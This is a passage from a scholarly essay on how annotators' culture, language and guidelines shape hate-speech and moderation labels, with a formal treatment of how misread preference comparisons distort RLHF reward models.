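A stereotype counted as familiar to a group if two of its three annotators recognised it. In every region, at least 10% of the stereotypes were familiar only to the group in North America. Both groups may be right, since each reported on the society around it. But an annotator in Delhi could miss an insult about Indians in an American post, despite belonging to the group it targets. With only three annotators on each side, some of the differences must be due to chance, and Jha and colleagues did not test how many. Only North Americans rated how offensive each trait was, so the dataset cannot show whether people in different regions find the same stereotype equally offensive.

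### Moral values and region

Davani and colleagues wanted to know whether people's moral values explain their labels better than where they live. Each participant used a five-point scale to rate 40 comments from a pool of 4,554. Half received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own. Everyone then answered 36 questions about moral values such as care, loyalty and respect for authority, and the researchers used the answers to sort people into six groups.

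The study used chance-corrected statistics to compare how much members of a group agreed with each other and with everyone else. Among participants in Sub-Saharan Africa, agreement was 0.14 with each other and 0.10 with outsiders. The ratio of the two, 1.36 before rounding, was the highest of any region. Among groups defined by moral values, the most cohesive had a ratio of 1.46, but members of another group agreed less with each other than with outsiders (0.75). Moral values therefore predict some people's labels better than region does, which supports the idea that part of the disagreement is about norms, but they are not a better predictor overall.

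The low absolute scores matter more for anyone choosing annotators. Agreement within a region never exceeded 0.14, so two people from the same region agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Davani and colleagues picked half of the comments because earlier annotators disagreed about them, and 40% because they mention groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. Agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher.

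### Reclaimed slurs

If the targeted group's judgment is the reference standard, its members should mostly agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* tested this with three slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and a misogynistic one (the b-word). The researchers recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and six to nine of them judged 100 posts for each slur. They decided whether a moderation system should report each post, first assuming that its author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming that the author did not.

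The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 when annotators imagined an author from the group, and between −0.06 and 0.25 when they imagined someone outside it. The highest value for any question was 0.33, for whether a post used the b-word in a derogatory way. The annotators had similar professional backgrounds, so a more varied sample might have agreed even less.

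*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* concludes that such disagreement is a meaningful signal, not annotator error. Interviews with seven of the annotators support this for some labels, since they linked their views on the slurs to their families and experiences. Yet some of the paper's examples involve missing knowledge. In one tweet, women "want a lemonade moment". One reader connected this with Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought the tweet was nonsense. Some annotators pointed out that the f-slur can mean a cigarette in British and Australian slang, which others may not have known.

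The posts also came without profiles or replies, so annotators often had too little information to tell how the writer meant the slur. One annotator declined to judge posts that also contained slurs against other groups, because the annotator didn't belong to those groups. Of the 300 posts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs, and no single community is the obvious judge of those.

### Who judged the English jokes?

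Jokes combine the problems of sarcasm and insult, but the newest benchmark, *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), cannot show how judgments of them vary between countries. The same seven annotators labelled each of its 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic text jokes as harmful or safe, along with thousands of memes and videos. All seven were native Arabic speakers who were fluent in English. Five lived in the Middle East and North Africa, and two were American or Canadian citizens of Arab ancestry. There was no separate group of native English speakers to compare them with.

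The annotators agreed on 92.1% of the text jokes, with a kappa of 0.87, far higher than in the studies of slurs and offensive comments. The guidelines may explain this more than how well people understood the jokes. Under one version of the rule, a joke is safe only if it has no sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar theme. Annotators can often spot such a theme without understanding the joke.

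Other jokes are harder to understand. One says that the speaker's wife is like a treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. An annotator who does not realise that the wife is dead and buried would read this as a compliment. The English jokes rely heavily on puns and double meanings, which non-native speakers seem most likely to miss. Annotators could look up unfamiliar expressions, but only if they noticed them. Sharshar and colleagues do not report agreement separately for the two languages. If all seven annotators missed the same pun, an AI system that understood it would lose marks.

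### Perspectives to keep or mistakes to remove

Davani and colleagues decline to call any culture's labels more correct than another's, and there is a good argument for this. Whether a joke offends people in India depends on how they react to it, so an Indian annotator who finds it offensive is like someone answering a survey, and an expert has no further fact to check. Deleting unusual answers would also remove the views of small groups first, because they are the easiest to outvote. A company that can dismiss inconvenient labels as mistakes can also make a dataset match its own policy.

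On the other hand, someone who has misread a post does not yet have a view about what it says. A South African annotator who learned what the Harlem joke meant would probably want to change the label. Keeping the first answer as a "South African perspective" would misrepresent that person and make South Africans seem indifferent to racism. Such errors also do not cancel out, because they are most common with insults that few outsiders know. As a result, the groups that annotators know least about get the least protection. Even mixed groups disagreed on about a fifth of the items, so some differing labels must come from haste or accident, and there is no reason to preserve those.

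The argument for keeping every label holds when the annotator understood the text, and the argument for deleting labels holds when the annotator didn't. Keeping every label therefore requires some evidence that the annotators understood what they read, and deleting a label requires evidence of a mistake beyond the fact that most others disagreed. None of these datasets contains enough evidence of either kind. If a developer averages all the labels into a single reward for training a model, nobody can tell from the reward which labels came from annotators who understood the text.

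A fairly simple experiment could supply the evidence:

1. Annotators write down what a post means and whom it targets, then label it.
2. Half of them read a short note explaining the slang or reference, and the other half read an equally long note about something irrelevant.
3. Everyone labels the post again.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 outsiders' labels differ from the insiders' majority. If outsiders change 9 of the 20 to the insiders' label after reading an explanation of the post, and 3 of 20 after reading an irrelevant note, then missing knowledge explains about 6 of the 20. Outsiders who described the post correctly from the start and kept their label probably have different norms. Asking annotators to label some posts again a few weeks later would show how many labels were careless.

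An explanation might also lead annotators to think the researchers consider the post hateful. To guard against this, the researchers could include harmless posts that only look insulting, such as British posts that use "fag" to mean a cigarette. For these, the explanation should make annotators less likely to label the post hateful.

CREHate could already support a weaker test, because people from four of its countries labelled both local and foreign posts. If Singaporeans' labels differ from everyone else's mainly on foreign posts, a likely cause is that Singaporeans lack the knowledge to understand those posts. If the labels differ just as much on posts from Singapore, the cause could be Singaporeans' norms or other annotators misreading the posts.

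### Country as a stand-in for culture

All these studies use country or region to represent culture, partly because it is easy to record. But the national samples also differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans through a service called Tictag and everyone else through Prolific. People in their twenties made up 73% of the South African annotators and 3% of the Americans. Age affected how well annotators understood sarcasm in the earlier English experiment, so it may explain some of the difference between South African and American ratings.

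A national majority vote can also hide the views of the group that a post attacks. One comment in CREHate complains that Malays in Singapore act "holier than thou". The Australian and British majorities called it hateful, but the Singaporean majority did not. Nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim, but only 5% of the Singaporean annotators were. If panels of five were drawn at random from these annotators, more than three-quarters would have no Muslim member. The "not hateful" label probably reflects the views of non-Malay Singaporeans, who know the local context well but are not the people being insulted.

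Countries also do not divide neatly into familiar blocs. In D3CODE, most annotators in North America and the Arab countries found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa did not. A project that recruited only Western Europeans to represent "the West" would have given the comment the opposite label to one that recruited North Americans.

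## Guidelines written in English and applied in other languages

Annotators in two countries can also disagree because the guidelines do not mean the same thing in both. Moderators who review posts in Burmese, Arabic or Quechua often apply rules drafted in English. If a rule depends on a distinction that the post's language doesn't make, even a moderator who understands the post perfectly may not know how to label it.

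In 2021 Facebook removed a Burmese post that discussed how to cut off money to Myanmar's military after its coup and appeared to swear about China. Facebook applied a rule that banned profanity aimed at people for their national origin. English usually distinguishes "China" from "the Chinese", but Rappler reported that Burmese uses one word, "ta-yote", for both the state and its people. The Oversight Board found that the post was about the state and ordered Facebook to restore it. Half a million people had seen the post and none had reported it, so probably few of them took it as an attack on Chinese people.

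The Board also asked Meta to make Facebook's internal rules available in the languages that moderators review. Meta declined, saying its moderators were all fluent in English and it wanted standard enforcement worldwide. After a later Arabic case, Meta added in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* that the rules change so often that translations could lag behind and lead to "unreliable interpretations". The concern is fair, but moderators who read the rules in English still have to translate them in their heads, and nobody checks those translations.

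In the Arabic case, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of slurs for effeminate men, with a caption saying it wanted to reclaim them. Meta's rules allow this. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post in turn, and three decided to remove it. Meta could not explain the errors because moderators do not record their reasons. The Board suspected the English guidance, which it said often relies on US-English structures that may not apply in Arabic. But the caption stated its purpose in both Arabic and English, so the three may have spotted a listed slur and stopped reading. One of the words was "zamel", the Moroccan slur that means a type of singing in Yemen. Meta later removed it from its general Arabic list but kept it on the Maghreb list.

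Rules written in one language sometimes miss harmful words in another. CDT (2025) interviewed former moderators who had used rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the terms were irrelevant in Quechua, and some abusive Quechua posts stayed up because their wording had no Spanish equivalent, which left moderators with no rule to cite. Tamil speakers complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies did not mention it. Facebook's hate speech policy listed caste by 2022, so this can't be true of every platform, but listing caste only helps if moderators recognise a caste insult.

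### "Shaheed" and "martyr"

The best-documented mismatch is the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr". In English, a martyr suffers or dies for a cause, and the word normally implies approval. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* explains that the Arabic word is broader and can refer to someone who dies for their country, while performing a religious duty, in a natural disaster or as a victim of violence. It is also a first name and, in some regions, a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the people killed in the Christchurch shooting.

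Meta keeps an unpublished list of dangerous people and organisations, based partly on US government lists, and used to ban praise of the most dangerous ones. It assumed that calling a listed person "shaheed" was always praise. The policy normally allowed news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation, but those exceptions did not cover this word. Meta thought "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

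One of the policy's public examples of praise called a convicted American terrorist a "martyr", and the Arabic version used "shaheed". The Oversight Board accepted that this translation was not necessarily wrong in that example, but Meta wrongly assumed that the two words were always equivalent.

Under the rule, Meta would remove a complaint about the state of a local road if the road was named after a listed person and its name included "shaheed". A moderator who removed the complaint would have understood it and applied the rule correctly, so the fault was in the rule, as with the "kalar" ban.

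Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020, failed to agree on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023. Some groups told the Board that allowing the word could help terrorists recruit and encourage violence against Jews. The Board found no research showing that use of the word causes violence, though it acknowledged individual cases in which a desire for martyrdom was linked to violent acts. It also commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts from after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, which found only two that supported Hamas. The review could not include posts that Meta had already removed, so it suggests that most surviving uses were harmless but provides little evidence about the removed ones.

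In March 2024 the Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Meta had proposed six signals. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, the company tested the shorter list on real posts from key markets, found that it caught the most harmful content, and agreed in July 2024 to adopt the recommendation in full.

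Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that, after the change, the Board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The new rule should produce an increase, but news events also affect how often people use the word. The number of posts does not measure whether moderators now judge them correctly.

### How survey researchers check translations

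Survey researchers have studied this problem for much longer, because a question that means different things in two languages can make two countries look different when they aren't. In their most popular check, back-translation, one person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original, as *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* describes.

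Back-translation would probably have missed the problem with "shaheed". "Martyr" would be translated as "shaheed" and then back as "martyr", so the two English versions would match. The check shows whether a word has a usual equivalent, but not its other meanings. *Development of a method and an assessment construct for person-centered translation*, a study of questionnaires about dementia, also concludes that back-translation cannot ensure equivalence.

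Many large surveys, including the European Social Survey, instead use a team method called TRAPD, which *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* calls the gold standard. It has five stages:

1. Translation: two translators usually work independently, and at least one should be a professional or a linguist.
2. Review: the translators discuss their versions with a reviewer.
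3. Adjudication: one person makes the final choices.
4. Pretesting: people like the intended respondents try out the questions.
5. Documentation: the team records what it decided and why.

Pretesting is the stage most likely to have caught the problem with "shaheed". In *Developing and Pilot Testing a Spanish Translation of CollaboRATE*, researchers translated a patient questionnaire, refined it through interviews with Spanish speakers and then tried it in a clinic. A platform could similarly ask Arabic-speaking moderators to apply a draft rule to 50 ordinary posts containing "shaheed" and explain each decision. They would probably find at least one post where the word is part of a street name or a surname.

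Team translation is slow. Survey researchers can settle their wording before interviews begin, but a platform keeps revising its rules. Meta's objection is therefore somewhat persuasive for frequent updates, but less so for a definition or example that stays in place for years, as the rule on "shaheed" did.

### Different thresholds for the same label

Even with a perfect translation, people may use a rating scale differently. Some avoid the ends of the scale, others favour them, and some tend to agree regardless of the question. Survey researchers call these habits response styles.

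How lenient a country's annotators seem may depend on the question, the scale and the material as well as on the country's norms. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), participants in China gave items an average offensiveness score below 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. In the meme study by Bui and colleagues, however, Chinese annotators labelled about 63% of the memes hateful, compared with 51% for US annotators.

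A simple model separates some of these possibilities. Let s be the severity of a post, b a group's threshold for calling a post hateful, and a how sharply the group distinguishes milder posts from more severe ones. Then

logit P(label = 1) = a(s − b)

where 1 means "hateful" and the logit of P is ln(P / (1 − P)). A group labels a post hateful half the time when its severity equals the group's threshold. Suppose a = 1.5 and s = 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the logit is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the group labels the post hateful 68% of the time. With a threshold of 1, the logit is −0.75 and the rate is 32%. The two groups can understand the post equally well and still give very different labels.

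The thresholds cannot be inferred from the rates alone, because the rates depend only on the difference between severity (s) and threshold (b). If Kenyans label 68% of Kenyan posts hateful and Peruvians label 32% of Peruvian posts hateful, the Peruvians' threshold may be one unit higher, or the thresholds may be the same and the Peruvian posts one unit milder. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

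To tell these apart, researchers need anchor items, which are posts that both groups label. If the groups label the same posts differently, the cause must be the annotators or the instructions they received. The table applies the formula to three anchors. Group C has the same threshold as group A but misses a coded insult in the second post, so it judges that post as if its severity were −1.

| Severity of anchor | Group A (threshold 0) | Group B (threshold 1) | Group C (threshold 0, misses the insult) |
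|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 32% | 18% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% | 95% |

Groups B and C both look lenient on the second post alone. But group B rates all three anchor posts lower, which suggests a higher threshold, while group C differs on only one, which suggests a comprehension error. A shift on every anchor isn't enough to identify the cause, since group B may have different norms or its translated guidelines may have used a stronger word for "hateful".

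Survey researchers test in stages whether groups can be compared, and Sang and Stanton applied this method to hate speech ratings by people of different ages and personalities. Configural invariance means that the questions measure the same underlying traits in each group. Weak invariance also requires each question to reflect its trait equally strongly in every group, much like having the same a. Strong invariance adds equal baselines, much like having the same b, and strict invariance adds equal random error. Comparing group averages is fair only if strong invariance holds.

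Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 annotators label a dataset of 50,070 comments. Each annotator labelled 20 comments plus six anchors from a shared reference set, which contained 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026). Because the annotators' comments overlapped, the researchers could estimate how strict each annotator was and adjust the comments' scores. Under this approach, strict and lenient annotators should disagree about borderline comments, and Kennedy and colleagues care more about whether each annotator is consistent than about whether they agree. But all the annotators were in the United States. A multilingual project would have to translate its anchors, which could change how severe they are.

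Showing that questions are equivalent across regions is difficult even in very large surveys. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) covers 1,378 questions and 155 countries, and tests whether the questions work the same way in five regions. For questions about the economic left and right, one region's results correlated with the others' at only 0.10 to 0.51, too weakly to say how the questions worked there. A separate check of individual questions required at least 300 answers per region. By comparison, CREHate, the dataset of English posts labelled in five countries, has five labels per country for each post.

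### The same annotators in two languages

Another approach is to have the same people label a post in both languages, which removes any difference between groups of annotators. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, did this with native German speakers fluent in English. Earlier research found that people judge moral dilemmas differently in a second language and feel the force of swearwords less. The researchers therefore expected annotators to change more labels when the language changed.

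Annotators labelled 96 comments, half in English and half in German, as hateful or not. At least two weeks later, they labelled them all again, with half of the comments now in the other language. The 22 annotators who passed every attention check gave the same label 72.3% of the time when the language stayed the same and 76.9% when it changed. The researchers had expected the opposite, though they suspect that 96 comments were too few to isolate an effect of language.

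When the same annotator labeled the same comment again in the same language, more than a quarter of the labels changed, which may be the more important result. Across all comments, individual annotators' consistency ranged from 20% to 91.6%.

The experiment translated the comments but kept the instructions in English, so it did not test translated guidelines. The comments came from the Fox News website and often concerned American events, so the German annotators were outsiders in either language. Stability is also an indirect test of whether people have a different threshold in a second language. Comparing how often annotators chose "hateful" in English and in German would be more direct, but Abercrombie and colleagues do not report this. They found that the annotators' majority matched the original labels on 74% of the English comments and 68.9% of the German ones, which may mean that translation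 made some comments less clear.

### Guidelines that impose one reading or invite many

A bad translation of the guidelines matters more when annotators rely on them heavily. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which impose one reading, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for the annotator's own. A platform that enforces a policy needs prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. The paper argues that most projects have not chosen between them, so their labels neither follow one standard consistently nor record people's opinions properly.

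To illustrate the difference, they gave three groups of 20 people in the UK the same 200 English tweets with different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Be objective, with a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Be objective, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines increased agreement, but asking people to be objective and giving them a short definition did not, so a translator has to get the details right. The effect may be smaller on ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues chose tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The experiment also does not show whether guidelines translated from another language would work as well.

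High agreement doesn't mean that a rule suits the language. Moderators could have applied the "shaheed" rule with perfect agreement and still removed complaints about roads. Descriptive guidelines avoid imposing a rule that doesn't fit, but they make it harder to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake. A project can also have annotators apply the rules first and then separately give their own view, as the study of deleted Arabic posts did with Facebook's rules.

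### One global rulebook or local rules

Meta, X and YouTube apply mostly the same policies everywhere. Company representatives told CDT that this treats people who post about the same event equally wherever they live, and makes it harder for governments to demand exceptions. Moderators said a single policy was easier to learn. It can also make appeals more useful, because one ruling can correct a rule worldwide. The Board's recommendation on "shaheed", for example, covered every language that has borrowed the word.

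A global rule can also protect local minorities. Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs applies even in countries that punish homosexuality, whose governments would be unlikely to write such a rule. But this protection is unreliable. Three moderators failed to apply the exception to the Instagram post about Arabic slurs, and Meta restored the post because an employee happened to flag it for internal review.

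Moderators who apply TikTok's regional rules told CDT that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it from Tunisia. The rule on sleeves may match what most people in the Gulf expect, but it silences women there who disagree. The moderators allowed videos about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania. Moderators often forgot which interpretation applied to which region.

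An Indian company banned criticism of the philosopher Periyar in Tamil but allowed it in other Indian languages. Periyar is widely celebrated in South India, so the rule restricts debate among the people who probably have the most reason to discuss him.

There is little evidence on whether global or local rules produce fewer errors. CDT surveyed 562 frequent social media users, and the share who said a platform had removed or restricted their content ranged from 22% among Kiswahili users to 58% among Tamil users. The gap may reflect unequal treatment, but the groups may also post about different things, and the figures do not separate platforms with global rules from those with local ones. A fairer test would have moderators judge the same posts under both sets of rules.

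Meta's policy on slurs combines the two approaches. The ban is global, but each "market", a combination of countries and languages, has its own list of slurs. Meta says that staff must assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a word before adding it to a list, and that it audits the lists every year. This seems sensible, because the general principle and its exceptions protect minorities everywhere, while people who know the language decide which words count as slurs.

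Local rules still need someone to keep them up to date. A policy lead at one American company told CDT that the team considered tailoring enforcement to a language only during a crisis or under government pressure. If local rules change only at those times, governments will influence them more than ordinary speakers do, which companies say a global rulebook is meant to prevent.

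## A formal account of how misjudged comparisons change a reward model

A wrong preference label can change how a reward model scores many other responses, whereas a wrong moderation decision affects one post. The damage depends heavily on whether annotators guessed or misread the content in the same way.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. If responses A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

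P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is 50%. This probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The gap, A's reward minus B's, equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who choose A.

A user might quote the Lil Durk lyric from the Chicago tweet and ask a chatbot what it means. Response A identifies the song, while response B treats the words as a confession and urges the user to call the police. If insiders prefer A 80% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, so with enough labels it reproduces the gap implied by those choices, whether or not the annotators understood the lyric.

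Developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the ideal result, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β pushes the chatbot harder towards high rewards. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B and β is 5, a reward gap of 1.39 in A's favour makes it give A 99.9% of the time.

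### Guessing and shared misreading

If 30% of annotators don't understand the lyric and pick at random, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%, of comparisons, and the reward gap shrinks to 0.90. If that 30% instead take the lyric for a confession and prefer B 80% of the time, A wins 62% and the gap is 0.49. If 70% misread it this way, A wins 38%, the gap becomes −0.49, and the reward model scores B, the mistaken response, higher.

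| Annotators | Choose A | Reward gap | Chatbot gives A (β = 5) | Majority of 3 picks A | Majority of 25 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insiders | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9% | 90% | over 99% |
| 30% guess | 71% | 0.90 | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| 70% guess | 59% | 0.36 | 86% | 63% | 82% |
| 30% misread | 62% | 0.49 | 92% | 68% | 89% |
| 70% misread | 38% | −0.49 | 8% | 32% | 11% |

Guessing can shrink the reward gap between A and B to zero but cannot reverse it. If annotators who misread the text favour B as strongly as insiders favour A, the gap reverses once misreaders make up more than half of the pool. A smaller share is enough when insiders' preference is weaker than misreaders'. For example, if insiders choose A 60% of the time and misreaders choose B 80% of the time, the gap reverses once misreaders exceed a quarter of the pool.

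A reward model learns from patterns across many pairs, so a single misjudged pair seldom matters much, but even a small bias can matter if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of only 0.12, and argues that such a shift could consistently favour one kind of response across a class of prompts. Annotators who label from one recognisable word, as they may have done with "you insect", could produce this kind of bias.

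### More annotators from the same pool

Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual argument for adding annotators. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) explains that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority vote less accurate.

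If each annotator has a 38% chance of choosing A, all three members of a panel choose A 5% of the time (0.38³), and exactly two choose it 27% of the time (3 × 0.38² × 0.62). The majority therefore picks A 32% of the time. With 25 annotators, this falls to 11%. Larger panels reduce the noise from guessing, but they also make a misreading shared by most of the pool look more certain.

Training on the majority's choice instead of the individual votes also enlarges the error. The gap widens from −0.49 to −0.74 with panels of three annotators and to −2.10 with panels of 25. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce votes to a majority label and treat the remaining disagreement as noise.

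These figures assume that an organiser draws each annotator independently from the pool. If each panel instead comes from a single office, where either everyone knows the lyric or nobody does, voting cannot correct the panels that misread it. When 30% of the pool misreads the lyric, large mixed panels pick A almost every time, but single-office panels pick it at most 70% of the time.

A vote that weights annotators by their known skill can work even when most of them are wrong, because an annotator known to be reliably wrong still provides information about the right answer. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) shows that such a vote works under weaker conditions than a simple majority vote. But measuring skill requires correct answers to compare with, and an organiser who is also an outsider may not have them.

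### Telling guesses from misreadings

The totals for A and B do not show whether annotators are misreading or guessing. The pool chooses A 62% of the time whether 30% of annotators misread the lyric or 60% guess. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no test based only on anonymous A/B choices can reliably separate such cases, however many choices it uses.

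Asking the same annotators again can distinguish a pool with misreaders from a pool with guessers. Two different annotators disagree 47% of the time in both pools, but an annotator who answers twice gives different answers 32% of the time in the pool with misreaders and 43% of the time in the pool with guessers. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the rate at which two annotators disagree and the rate at which one annotator's answers differ measures how much of the disagreement is stable. The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so annotators who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

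Asking annotators the same question again cannot distinguish a stable misreading from a difference in norms, because their answers would be consistent in either case. An option to decline, like the "I don't know" answer in CREHate, would identify only annotators who know they are guessing.

Asking annotators for their reasons after they choose is also an unreliable check. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses. On some trials, they were then secretly shown the other response as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and some then praised details of the response they had rejected. This is another reason to have annotators say what a text means before they choose.

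### Quality checks that remove insiders

Some projects keep only the pairs on which annotators agree. Suppose that three people judge each pair and the project drops any pair without a unanimous answer. This triples the reward gap, whichever way it points. When 30% of annotators guess, the gap grows from 0.90 to 2.69, as intended. When 70% misread the text, the gap goes from −0.49 to −1.47, and A's share of the labels falls from 38% to 19%.

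A project might screen annotators with ten test questions written by outsiders, three of which depend on a local reference that the outsiders misread. Suppose every annotator has a 90% chance of matching the official answer on each of the other seven, while on each of those three the chance is 20% for insiders and 80% for outsiders. If the pass mark is eight, 87% of outsiders pass but only 27% of insiders do, so a pool that was half insiders would become 24% insiders. On pairs like those three, the share of annotators choosing the response that insiders prefer would fall from 50% to 34%, so the test alone would turn a tie into a clear preference for the outsiders' choice.

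Developers also use models to find suspect labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reversed the labels of the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference and found that the reward model improved on held-out data. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed human labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions, which made up 25% of the preference dataset HH-RLHF and 20% of another, TL;DR. Chatbots trained on the reversed labels did better on both datasets.

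These results suggest that many of the reversed labels were wrong, but an average improvement can hide losses on rare material. *RLTHF* concludes only that reversal corrects more labels than it makes wrong. If outsiders supplied most of the labels, a model trained on them would tend to disagree with insiders on the pairs that need local knowledge.

### A minority can change the ranking

Misreaders who are as sure as insiders must form a majority to reverse the reward when there are only two responses, but a minority can be enough when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not shown to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to labels from mixed groups ranks responses by Borda count, a voting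 rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others.

In a hypothetical example, annotators rank three responses to a joke from best to worst. Insiders, who make up 60% of the annotators, rank them B, C, A, putting A last because it treats the joke as a serious threat. The other 40% miss the joke and rank them A, B, C.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
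|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 40% | 0.4 |
| B | 60% | – | 100% | 0.8 |
| C | 60% | 0% | – | 0.3 |

The reward model ranks A above C, although 60% of annotators prefer C. This is because training adjusts each reward until the response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards must rank the responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, which imply that 58% of annotators prefer A to C, when only 40% do.

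In this example, A overtakes C once more than a third of annotators miss the joke. A minority can also keep the insiders' favourite from winning. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue above red and red above green, while the other two rank red first and blue last. With two points for first place and one for second, red beats blue by seven points to six. If those two people had misread the question, their mistake would have kept the majority's first choice from winning.

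Borda count can also limit the damage. If 60% of annotators missed the joke, B would still rank first, with an average of 0.7 against 0.6 for A, because everyone prefers B to C. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would put A first. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. If 40% missed the joke, Copeland would give the insiders' order, B, C, A. In this example, majority voting is therefore better than Borda count when misreaders are a minority and worse when they are a majority.

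Neither rule accounts for how much a response matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of its users are better off and slightly prefer other information. Similarly, a slur that most annotators do not recognise may barely affect their choices while seriously offending the people it targets.

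*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that fitting one reward to users with different preferences can produce a chatbot that serves them much worse on average than the best possible one. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on people's preferences between responses without first scoring each response, has a better worst-case guarantee. But it still treats every choice as evidence of what the annotator values, so it wouldn't correct for an annotator misreading a response.

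### When the Borda result fails

The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited labels and an even sample of response pairs. In practice, a chatbot usually generates the responses and may produce some far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues therefore define the average win rate relative to how often each response appears. In the joke example, A outranks C only if B makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. If B made up a tenth and A and C split the rest equally, C would outrank A. Adding many paraphrases of B could reverse the order again without anyone changing their opinion.

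According to *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), the Borda and Bradley-Terry rankings may differ if annotators do not compare every pair. The number of annotators per pair may also matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that the reward respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. This result would protect insiders only where most evaluators understood the text.

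The proof also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently, but a real reward model uses the same parameters to score all responses. Changing them to fit one comparison can make the model fit another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model with shared parameters can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. So the Borda ranking is a guide to the target of training, but a real reward model may rank responses differently.

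Finally, the prompt may reveal the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their theory on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models could infer from the prompt which standard applied, so the researchers had a language model relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. A prompt's language or dialect, such as Amharic or Chicago slang, is also visible to a reward model. The model could therefore learn the outsiders' reading for those prompts alone and still work normally elsewhere. When insiders and outsiders both label prompts in the same dialect, however, the prompt doesn't indicate who supplied which label.

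### What experiments have measured

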